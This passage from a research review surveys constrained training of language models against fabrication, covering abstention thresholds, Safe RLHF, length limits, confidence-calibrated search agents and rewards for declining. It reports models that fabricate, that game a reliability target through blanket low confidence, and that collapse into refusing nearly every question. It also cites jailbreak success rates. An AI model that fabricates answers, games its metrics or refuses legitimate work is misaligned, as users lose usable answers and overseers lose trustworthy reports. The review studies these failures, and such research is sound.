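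One result is close to a 2% limit. Qwen3-8B answered 46% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, both before and after capability training to improve its accuracy. Training reduced its wrong answers from 5.1% to 3.1% of the questions it answered, or from 2.3% to 1.4% of all questions. However, the trained model still left more than half of the questions unanswered, and when it answered 60% of them, it was wrong on 3.5% of all questions.

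These figures are based on a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues refitted the probe after training. Refitting mattered because accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who kept the old score and threshold could not assume the error rate was unchanged.

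Abstention was also easier to control with the threshold than through training. Zhang and colleagues compared the threshold with TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives abstentions an intermediate reward. Changing that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. At equal coverage, the probe method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average.

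The experiments covered only question answering, and Zhang and colleagues leave agents to future work. A system can withhold a doubtful answer before the user sees it, but that wouldn't undo a payment an agent has already sent. For agents, the threshold would have to apply before each consequential action.

### Training a policy and a threshold together

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) adjust the threshold during training. In their system, a cheap model attempts a question and GPT-4o checks the attempt. A small neural network then chooses the cheap model's answer, GPT-4o's answer or another round, with a maximum of four. Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO) trains only this small network, using an update based on CPO, to reduce the cost of calls to GPT-4o.

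The network follows every option whose probability is above a threshold, so it can produce a list of answers. The list must contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and questions that no sequence of choices would have answered correctly count as successes. CCPO adjusts the threshold after each training question, and a final calibration on 200 held-out questions sets the threshold used after training.

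The table shows the success rate and total cost in cents for 200 test questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Test and cheap model | CPO alone | CPO, threshold added afterwards | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 83.2%, 4.7¢ | 90.5%, 7.8¢ | 90.2%, 6.6¢ |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 82.9%, 4.7¢ | 93.2%, 8.0¢ | 90.1%, 7.1¢ |
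| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 70.0%, 9.2¢ | 90.2%, 22.3¢ | 92.0%, 7.9¢ |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.0%, 6.8¢ | 91.7%, 12.1¢ | 90.1%, 10.8¢ |

CPO alone missed the 90% target in every setting, even though its training problem included the target. It also had to give a single answer, which made the target harder to reach. Adding a threshold afterwards brought it up to the target but raised the cost. CCPO met the target at 11% to 16% lower cost in three settings and 64% lower cost in the fourth.

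However, Si and colleagues' target would not limit fabrication. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-2-7B, the lists contained 2.35 answers on average, and a list with one right answer and several invented ones can meet the target. Questions that neither model could answer, which an honest agent should decline, count as successes whatever the system outputs.

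## What happened when language models were trained under other limits?

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models under limits on harmful content, response length, output format and several other properties. Many of these models ended up within their limit or close to it. But some met it only on their training prompts, and few of the experiments tested whether a model could keep gaining ability while staying within the limit.

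### Harmful responses and over-optimized rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training favors the kind they prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. They object to asking people for a single preference, because each person must then decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

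Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response safe or unsafe. The workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model. Rankings alone don't show where harm begins, so the cost model also learned from the safety labels, through this extra term in its loss:

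−log σ(s × C)

Here C is the model's cost score for a response, and s is +1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The term pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Ideally, every response would score at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues limited the average score instead and adjusted a multiplier to enforce the limit.

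The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful responses, and added those prompts to the training set. On a separate evaluation set, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared responses, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

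Both qualities improved, but each round also brought new prompts and new human labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. Dai and colleagues limited an average score rather than the share of responses that were harmful. Peng and colleagues found that a model can meet such a limit while still giving many harmful responses.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used a constraint for a different purpose, to keep training from pushing the reward too high. A learned reward model measures quality imperfectly, so past some point a model can raise its score while its responses get worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reruns their method as a baseline, first trains models to maximize the reward without the constraint. It compares their scores with those from a more trusted "gold" model to find the reward level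 at which the two diverge. A further training run then aims for that level while keeping the model as close as possible to where it started. This method constrains the reward itself, and choosing the target requires extra training and a trusted evaluator.

Most successors to Safe RLHF kept its two goals but changed the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several, including the high-confidence version by Chittepu and colleagues; RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs; and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the model frozen and adjusts the balance between the goals as the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that handle images as well as text. It estimates the cost from a moving average, which smooths out some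 of the noise between batches. Liu, Kline and Wei supplied the convergence rates that Safe RLHF lacked, though only for idealized policies.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Adjusting a multiplier during training is expensive and can be unstable. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, avoids it by calculating the multiplier in advance. With a KL term of strength β, the best policy for any multiplier is a reweighted version of the reference model. The dual function therefore has an explicit formula:

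D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log(average over reference responses of exp((r − λ(c − d))/β))

D can be calculated entirely from responses the reference model has already written. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them for reward and safety, and found the λ that minimized D. With one limit, the search is over a single number.

They then trained the language model once, on preference pairs. A program scored each response as its reward minus λ times its cost, then drew the winner of each pair at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. A response that scored one point higher won 73% of the time. Unlike ordinary preference labels, these labels reflect the limit through λ. With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, DPO on them leads to the best policy for that λ.

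The saving is largest for a developer comparing several limits, because the same scored responses can be used for all of them. Huang and colleagues also describe a second version for developers without reward and safety models. They train one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, then use the two models' probabilities as scores.

Huang and colleagues tested eight targets for how much safer Alpaca-7B should become. On held-out prompts, the trained models came close to the predicted improvements and nearly satisfied the constraints, as measured by the same cost model used to set the targets. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, the method also gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than DPO or the first-round Safe RLHF model.

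The calculation assumes that the reference model's sampled responses already show what the trained model could do. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and β is 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. On a prompt where the reference model succeeds 0.5% of the time, the best policy would succeed 99% of the time. But 128 sampled responses have a 53% chance of containing no successes, and the calculation would then treat the prompt as unsolvable. Capability training largely targets such prompts, so a multiplier calculated this way could be badly wrong for it.

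The formula also treats each response as a single choice. An agent can't change the probabilities of what its tools return, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to tasks where tool results are unpredictable. Once training begins, nothing corrects the multiplier if the model misses its target.

### Five later experiments

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, which makes them slow and expensive. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained models on mathematics with GRPO while limiting their average response length. The usual cost, which rises with every token, made the model collapse into extremely short, useless responses, because a shorter response scored better even when it was already within budget. They replaced it with a cost only for tokens over the budget:

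cost = max(0, (length − budget)/budget)

The multiplier still followed the plain average length, but with a cap so that a correct long answer would not score below a wrong short one. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the model trained with the new cost reached 48.3% accuracy on test problems and used 2,119 tokens per response. The model trained with the usual cost reached 47.4% and used 3,281 tokens, even though that cost had pushed it toward shorter responses.

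Constraint-Rectified Training (CRT), by Wu and colleagues, switches between shortening responses and restoring accuracy. A frozen copy of the original model sets the accuracy floor, so nobody has to guess what accuracy is attainable. When responses stop getting shorter, a second stage raises accuracy while holding their length steady.

In ConstrainedSQL, Chen, Pham and colleagues rewarded database queries that returned the right result. They required at least 95% of responses to pass each of five automatic checks. Two checked that the response had the right format and that the query ran. The other three set a minimum response length and bounds on how much of the response the answer and the query took up.

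Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, rewrote the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task, and left its parameters unchanged. A second language model read records of the agent's failures, along with the current multipliers, and proposed new prompts. The program kept the prompts with the highest Lagrangian scores and raised the multiplier of any limit that the best ones exceeded. The agents handled simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Their limits covered requests for a human agent, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the length of the prompt.

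Those quantities are all easy to count or check. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) constrains how well a model obeys its system prompt when the user wants something else, which requires judgment to measure. In one example, the system prompt forbids direct answers and the user asks for one. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades every response from 0 to 1 on obeying the system prompt and, separately, on serving the user. Training raises the grade for serving the user while keeping the average grade for obeying the system prompt at 0.7 or more.

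The table shows the main results. For CRT, the limit is the original model's accuracy, before a small allowance.

| Method | Limit | Value reached on test prompts | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average of at most 2,000 tokens | 2,462 tokens | Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3% |
| CRT, DeepSeek-1.5B | Accuracy of about 84.8% | 85.4% | Responses 27% shorter |
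| CRT, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy of about 65.8% | 63.0% | Responses 45% shorter |
| ConstrainedSQL | Five checks, each passed by at least 95% of responses | Reported only for training | Accuracy 1.0 to 3.7 points above a reproduced baseline |
| CAPO, two models in three domains | Three limits in each setting | All met in all six settings | Success rose in four settings, stayed level in one and fell in one |
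| HIPO, five models | Average obedience grade of at least 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.70 on conflicting prompts, 0.72 to 0.77 on the others | Grade for serving the user rose in all five models |

### Did the limits hold on new prompts?

LACONIC kept the average response length close to its budget during training, but exceeded it by 23% on the test problems. Tighter budgets led to larger misses, with an average of 1,643 tokens on a budget of 1,000. One reason is that some of the tests were hard. The model trained with a 2,000-token budget averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 3,976 on the much harder AIME. Training also cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. Token counts are exact, so the misses came from changed conditions and not from a faulty judge. Similarly, models trained by Girgis and colleagues met a limit on wrong answers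 in training but exceeded it on test problems.

CAPO has the best record of meeting countable limits. The original prompt and two competing methods each met every limit in only one of the six settings, and a third method never did. But CAPO barely met one limit, scoring 104.9 for excess tool use against a limit of 105. The airline results also differ in steps of five percentage points, as they would with 20 test tasks. For a yes-or-no failure such as fabrication, even no failures in 20 independent tasks would show only that the rate is probably below 14%.

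Dong and colleagues also added random noise to the costs used to adjust the multipliers. The retail agent stayed within its limits when the noise was mild, but the airline and telecom agents broke at least one. Noise in an estimated fabrication rate could cause the same problem.

HIPO met its limit for all five models, if the conflicting and non-conflicting prompts count equally. Phi-3 scored 0.68 where the system prompt and the user conflicted, but its 0.74 on the other prompts offset this. An average grade of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of responses obeyed. The same judge graded the responses in training and in the main test, although Chen, Luo and colleagues report that other leading models gave highly consistent grades.

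HIPO training also had some benefit outside the original task. When a small Qwen3 model was given a system prompt about safety, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 30.6% of the time before HIPO training and 22.6% after. Unnecessary refusals rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, whereas ordinary training on example responses raised them to 28.1%.

Training has therefore succeeded under both counted and judged limits, but the successes are easier to trust when a program can count the constrained quantity. Huang and colleagues checked their judged limit with the same model that had helped set it. In the Safe RLHF run by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged about five times as many responses unsafe as the training cost model did. Detecting most fabrication also requires a judge, although a program can count simple cases such as calls to nonexistent tools.

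### Would a fixed penalty have worked as well?

Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training models with Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier during training, and with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier. A better weight might lie in the wide gaps between those tested, such as between 2 and 5. In the classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, the correct multiplier fell in a similar gap.

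The one-shot method keeps its multiplier fixed throughout training, yet it achieved a better trade-off than the first-round Safe RLHF model. This suggests that a well-chosen fixed multiplier can work about as well as an adjusted one. However, Huang and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with training on preference pairs, so the multiplier may not explain the difference.

LACONIC did better than an earlier method with a fixed length penalty, which reached 47.2% accuracy with 3,277 tokens per response, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues report only one setting of that penalty. Wu and colleagues compared CRT with O1-Pruner, which balances accuracy and length with a fixed weight, and they also report only one setting. On Qwen3-4B, O1-Pruner reached 62.7% accuracy with 1,394 tokens, almost the same as CRT's 63.0% with 1,361. On DeepSeek-1.5B, CRT had a clearer advantage, with slightly higher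 accuracy and responses 17% shorter.

Wu and colleagues also built a version of their method with a multiplier, but for this task it protected accuracy less well than switching between the two goals. With the multiplier, DeepSeek-1.5B's accuracy on problems like those in training fell from 84.8% to 82.3%. Switching, without CRT's second stage, kept it at 84.5% with responses only about 4% longer.

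In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues trained the model that rewrites the prompts, still without changing the agent. They compared this with training the agent itself under two sets of fixed penalties. On Qwen3-8B, each set of penalties met the limits in only one of the three domains. On Qwen3-32B, both sets met the limits in all three, but average success fell from 28% to 21% under the looser penalties and to 5% under the stricter ones. Prompt rewriting raised it to 31% when the model revised each prompt twice. The two approaches changed different parts of the system, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

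ConstrainedSQL's baseline, SQL-R1, used a hand-designed reward, and HIPO did not compare its method with a fixed weighted sum. None of these studies searched closely for the best fixed weight and then tested it against an adjusted multiplier with everything else the same.

### Was capability rising?

LACONIC and CRT mainly aimed to preserve accuracy while making responses shorter. Liu, Zhao and colleagues started one experiment from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Even GRPO without a length penalty lowered the model's average test accuracy from 51.1% to 48.4%, so there was no improvement for the length limit to hold back.

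ConstrainedSQL trained for correct answers, which is closer to capability training, and it did somewhat better than the reproduced baseline on every test. But meeting its limits partly helps with the task, since a query that doesn't run can't return the right result. A limit on fabrication is harder to meet if a guess can earn the reward.

CAPO improved task success in four settings without changing the agent's parameters, so the gains came from better instructions. In the airline domain, GPT-5.1's success fell from 55% to 45%. This decline appears in the paper's results table, although the text reports no decline in any setting. The original prompt had exceeded two of the three limits there, so meeting them may have caused the ten-point drop.

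HIPO comes closest to the fabrication problem. When Chen, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to serve the user, its grade for serving the user rose sharply but its grade for obeying the system prompt fell, much as rewarding only task success has increased fabrication. When they trained it with the limit, both grades rose.

| Qwen3-4B | Obedience, conflicting prompts | Serving the user, conflicting prompts | Obedience, other prompts | Serving the user, other prompts |
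|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Trained only to serve the user | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Trained with HIPO | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The model trained under the limit kept about 71% of the unconstrained gain in serving the user on prompts where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, and 81% on the others. Some loss on the conflicting prompts was unavoidable, because giving users everything they asked for would have meant disobeying the system prompt. A higher grade for serving users doesn't necessarily reflect a new ability, though. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.5% before HIPO training and 59.2% after.

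## Has anyone put a limit on fabrication itself?

Two published experiments trained search agents under limits on something close to fabrication. One required an agent's stated confidence to match whether its answer was right, and the other capped claims that the agent's sources did not support. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that limits the rate of invented tool calls while training a model to reason. Other teams have rewarded models for declining when unsure, without setting a limit.

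### A search agent that states its confidence

In *Deliberative Searcher*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. (They are a different team from the Yin, Sha and colleagues who studied tool hallucination.) The agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each search or document, and another with its final answer. In one example, a user asks how many more blocks the language model BERT base has than the original Transformer. The agent's confidence is 4 after it finds the figure for BERT, drops to 2 when the next search is ambiguous, and rises to 9 once it has read both sources.

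Only the final score affects training. A score of 5 or more counts as certain, and a lower score counts as unsure. Reliability is the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and unsure. The constraint requires an average reliability of at least 0.9.

If the response has the correct format, its reward is:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 if right) + λ × (1 if reliable)

A response in the wrong format receives no reward. A separate language model grades the answer as right or wrong. The multiplier starts at 0.01, and the program adjusts it after each GRPO update by the multiplicative rule, with a learning rate of 0.1. If reliability is 0.6, the multiplier grows by about 3% per step.

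Yin, Wang and colleagues trained three models this way, using questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several documents. They tested the models on those three benchmarks and on two harder ones that use live web search, GAIA and xbench-deepsearch. Confident wrong answers are the closest measure of fabrication in these tests, although some are mistakes rather than fabrications. The 7-billion-parameter agent gave confident wrong answers to 2% of questions on average, compared with 54% for R1-Searcher, an earlier search agent of the same size. The two agents had almost the same accuracy, at 35% and 34%.

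Better search results do not explain the difference. When the researchers gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the documents that the trained agent had found, it was confidently wrong on 41% of questions from the three training benchmarks, compared with 5% for the trained agent. On questions from the other two benchmarks, the rates were 60% and 1%.

### What happened to the confident right answers

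The published results give accuracy, reliability and the share of confident wrong answers, but not the share of confident right ones. Two subtractions recover it:

- wrong and unsure = 1 − accuracy − wrong and certain
- right and certain = reliability − wrong and unsure

The table applies them to the averages over all five benchmarks, so the first three columns of percentages are derived and could be off by a point or two because of rounding.

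| Model | Right and certain | Right but unsure | Wrong and unsure | Wrong and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, 7B | 34% | 0% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 21% | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| Deliberative Searcher, 7B | 12% | 23% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 30% | 1% | 28% | 41% |
| Deliberative Searcher, 72B | 32% | 16% | 43% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 1% | 21% | 24% |

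The small agent is both right and certain on about 12% of questions, roughly a third as many as R1-Searcher, and it marks most of its right answers as doubtful. A user who relied only on its confident answers would get far fewer errors but also far fewer answers.

The larger agent did better. Training cut its confident wrong answers from 41% to 9%, while its confident right answers stayed near 30%. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, but it gave nearly all of the additional right answers with low confidence. About 22% of its confident answers were still wrong.

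All three trained models averaged 0.75 reliability on the test questions, well below the 0.9 target. Confident errors and needless doubt both lower reliability, so the target allows them on at most 10% of questions combined. The 7B agent had 2% confident errors and 23% needless doubt, while the 72B agent had 9% and 16%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such training, also scored 0.75, with 24% confident errors and almost no needless doubt. A limit on reliability therefore doesn't hold the rate of confident errors fixed, because a model can make more of them and keep the same reliability if it shows less needless doubt.

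A model can also easily score high on reliability when it usually gets the questions wrong. On GAIA and xbench-deepsearch, the 7B agent was right only 15% of the time, so always reporting low confidence would have scored 0.85. The agent scored 0.89 and 0.86. Yin, Wang and colleagues see these results as a sign of genuine awareness of uncertainty, but the agent was certain on only about 6% and 3% of the questions. HotpotQA provides better evidence, because always reporting low confidence would have scored 0.38 there and the agent scored 0.65.

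Raising the multiplier λ cannot make this agent more careful about when it reports certainty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, reporting certainty adds λ*p* to the expected reward and reporting doubt adds λ(1 − *p*). Certainty therefore brings the higher reward whenever *p* is above 50%, whatever the value of λ. Raising λ only makes reliability count more relative to accuracy. If λ rose above 0.9, an agent with less than an even chance of being right would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence. Accuracy rose during training, so there is no sign that this happened, but a limit on fabrication should not create that incentive.

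The confidence scores contain useful information. When the 7B agent made 16 attempts at each question, a vote weighted by confidence was right 55.1% of the time, versus 53.2% for a simple majority. Lowering the cutoff for certainty after training might therefore recover some of the right but unsure answers, while also adding confident errors. Yin, Wang and colleagues used only a cutoff of 5.

### Did the adjustable weight matter?

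Yin, Wang and colleagues also trained a model with λ fixed at 0.1. Around step 100, it began reporting low confidence on every question. The model with the adjustable multiplier kept reporting different confidence levels for different answers.

This shows that a weight of 0.1 was a bad choice, but the researchers tried no other fixed weight. They acknowledge that some fixed weights may work well for a particular model, but argue that finding them takes a resource-intensive search that may have to be repeated for the next model. Their own settings worked on three models without adjustment, which is a practical advantage even though none of them reached the target.

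The two runs also differed in how they started. The adjustable multiplier began at 0.01, a tenth of the fixed weight, and could grow by at most 9.4% per step, so it needed at least 26 steps to reach 0.1. During that time the model trained mainly for accuracy. A smaller fixed weight, or one that rose from 0.01 on a preset schedule, might have prevented the collapse just as well. A new run could test this by replaying the multiplier's recorded path as a preset schedule, without adjusting it in response to average reliability.

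### A limit on unsupported claims

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a limit closer to fabrication. Their agent can search, read a passage, or check whether a text supports a claim. It finishes by either answering with a list of supporting passages or abstaining. It earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the list is complete.

Training maximizes this reward under limits on two per-episode averages, 0.08 for unsupported final claims and 0.01 for attempts to open data reserved for the evaluator. The multipliers start at zero, follow the projected gradient rule and cannot exceed 10.

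Meng and colleagues mainly wanted a better way to reward individual decisions. In their method, a program returns to a saved point in an episode, runs both the agent's chosen action and an alternative, and has the same model finish each attempt. The difference between the final scores estimates how much the choice mattered. They tested this "decision credit" on MuSiQue with and without the limits, so the limits' effect can be seen. Each row is an average over eight training runs.

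| Training | Right answer with complete evidence | Share of claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 30.14% | 17.30% |
| Reward and limits | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| Reward and decision credit | 36.15% | 14.05% |
| Reward, decision credit and limits | 36.82% | 6.28% |

The limits cut the rate of unsupported claims by nearly eight percentage points, with or without decision credit. Task success rose by less than a point, which is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The starting model, trained only on worked examples, had succeeded on 22.93% of the questions, so capability grew substantially under the limits. This is the most favorable result so far for constrained training against fabrication.

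However, the reward made the limit easier to meet. The agent got no reward for a lucky guess unless it also listed all the right evidence, so unsupported claims rarely increased its reward. The reward and the limit conflict more when the reward depends only on the answer, as it did in the tool-use training that raised hallucination.

It is also unclear whether the agents stayed within the limit of 0.08, which applies to the average cost per episode. The table gives a share of claims, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In a separate audit, three people read each agent's responses to 600 prompts without knowing which agent had written them. They looked for unsupported claims, contradictory citations, and answers presented as fact on insufficient evidence. By majority vote, 12.2% of responses from the agent with ordinary constrained training had such a fault, compared with 7.7%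 (95% interval 5.7% to 9.8%) from the agent that also had decision credit. Even the better agent may therefore exceed 8% on this measure. The audit included no agent trained without limits.

In a further test, which resembles the missing-tool problem, Meng and colleagues took questions that the evidence answered and removed a necessary passage. In one example, the passages state that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum and was born in Bellhaven, and the question asks for the founder's birthplace. When the researchers removed the sentence about Bellhaven, a comparison agent still answered "Bellhaven", while the agent with decision credit and limits replied that the evidence did not give a birthplace. That agent responded correctly in 74.8% of such cases, compared with 63.5% for the agent with ordinary constrained training. Even the better agent failed in about a quarter of these cases, which its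 limit on ordinary questions had not covered.

### Rewards for declining, without a limit

Most attempts to train models not to guess set a reward for each kind of answer and accept whatever fabrication rate results. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, it also trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including declining.

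The table shows wrong and right answers as percentages of all questions, averaged over four benchmarks. "With retrieval" means the model also received documents.

| Model | Before: wrong / right | Accuracy reward: wrong / right | TruthRL: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, with retrieval | 54.1 / 37.7 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieval | 46.5 / 38.6 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 14.6 / 37.6 |
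| Llama3.1-8B, without retrieval | 53.1 / 32.1 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without retrieval | 61.4 / 22.7 | 70.6 / 28.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |

TruthRL greatly reduced wrong answers in all four settings. The model gave more right answers than before training in only one of them, where its gain was a little under half of the gain from the accuracy reward. In the other three, its share of right answers fell by one to four points. Some of the accuracy reward's gain came from guessing, so TruthRL could not have kept all of it.

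The same reward also led to very different error rates on different question sets. Without retrieval, the Qwen model trained with TruthRL gave wrong answers to 5.3% of the questions in MuSiQue and 25.0% of those in NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. A developer who needed a particular rate would have to adjust the reward and train again.

Wei and colleagues tried two other rewards for declining, using Llama with retrieval on CRAG, the benchmark they trained on. The shares of right answers below follow from their figures for wrong answers and declined questions.

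| Reward for declining | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

Here the reward worked as a rough control, although its lowest error rate was still far above 2%.

In other models the control is abrupt. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They used the same rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining to answer.

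| Reward for declining | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's collapse is clear. It fits the pattern in *Honesty Is a Race*, where the model answered or declined nearly everything depending on whether the penalty was above or below break-even. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, so its break-even reward for declining was −0.06. Qwen started at 67.5%, so its break-even reward was 0.35, just above the highest reward in the table.

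Granite behaved differently on competition mathematics. With a reward of −0.25 for declining, its share of right answers rose from 49.6% to 66.0% and its wrong answers fell from 50.4% to 34.0%, but it never declined. Before training, it had declined on only 0.03% of problems even when the prompt offered the option. GRPO can reinforce only responses the model produces, so there were almost no refusals to reward. A multiplier would not have solved this, because it only changes the scores of sampled responses. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on examples that ended in "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5 for declining, wrong answers then fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, to 35%.

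### Why fabrication needs a second limit, on coverage

One of the models trained by Jha and colleagues got 2.0% of the mathematics problems wrong, solved 1.9% and declined 96.1%. It was a version of Granite that had first learned from examples to decline the problems it used to get wrong, and had then trained with a reward of 0 for declining.

Wei and colleagues saw something similar with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say it doesn't know the answers to questions it failed earlier. They used R-Tuning to train Llama on CRAG, then tested the model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The trained model gave wrong answers to only 6.4% of the problems, the lowest rate of any method compared. But it solved only 2.4% of them, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%.

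In theory, a limit on fabrication should not need a second constraint to prevent excessive refusals. The goal is to maximize reward within the limit, and a model that declines everything earns no task reward, so ideal training would not produce one if a more useful model also met the limit. Actual training can still get stuck with a model that always refuses. Once every response in a GRPO group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and the update has no direction. The multiplier will fall because the fabrication rate is zero, but that does not help if the model no longer samples any answers.

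Deliberative Searcher shows a different problem. Its task reward was the same for a right answer at confidence 2 as at confidence 9, so only the reliability term favored expressing confidence. Accuracy could rise while the share of answers a user could rely on fell. If an agent can add a disclaimer to every answer without losing reward, a limit on confident errors must be paired with a penalty for needless disclaimers.

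A cautious developer may also choose too large a penalty. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that, for an ideal model that knows its chances of being right, a penalty of 1/α − 1 per wrong answer keeps the share of questions answered wrongly at or below α, whatever the mix of questions. For a 2% limit, the penalty is 49, and the model answers only when it is at least 98% sure. In the earlier example, where the model's chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 4 was enough to meet the limit, and the model answered 18% of questions correctly. With a penalty of 49, it would answer only 2% correctly. The proof also shows that the best multiplier depends on the mix of questions, even if the model's chance of being right on each question stays the same.

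A second limit can rule out these outcomes by requiring a minimum amount of useful work. For a tool-using agent, the problem might be:

maximize task reward, subject to

- fabrication on at most 2% of prompts
- an attempt on at least 90% of the prompts that the available tools can handle

Each limit applies to the average of a quantity that a program can record for each episode, so both fit the constrained framework and each gets its own multiplier. Roy and colleagues used the same approach when their game character obeyed every rule but stopped reaching its goal.

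The second limit must exclude prompts that the agent ought to decline. Suppose 30% of prompts need a missing tool. An honest agent can then attempt at most 70% of prompts, and a 2% allowance for fabrication raises that to 72%. If the developer required attempts on 80% of all prompts, no agent could satisfy both limits, and both multipliers would keep rising.

With tools, the developer can tell these prompts apart because they decide which tools to supply. With factual questions, whether the model should decline depends on what it knows, which changes during training. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question from the original model and marked the question as unknown if none was right. Rewarding the model for declining those questions did not help. The average gap between right and wrong answers fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2 points, which Wei and colleagues attribute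 to the labels staying fixed while the model kept learning. Requiring a minimum share of confident right answers would avoid such labels, but the developer would still have to guess what share was attainable.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instead maximizes coverage, the number of right answers a model releases, under two limits. One limits how often the model answers questions that have no answer, and the other limits how often it releases wrong answers to questions that do. This separates two failures that a single error rate combines. A task that needs a missing tool belongs with the questions that have no answer. The experiment applies thresholds to trained models rather than training them, and its limits are loose, at 15% and 50%. Each model could also answer only 8 to 17 of the test questions correctly, so the experiment illustrates the formulation more than it measures how much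 coverage the limits take away.

### What a test with tools would involve

An experiment on tool fabrication could reuse the SynTool problems that Yin, Sha and colleagues used to train their model to reason and act. Those problems always come with a suitable tool, so the experimenters would have to add prompts where the suitable tool is missing or the only tool is useless.

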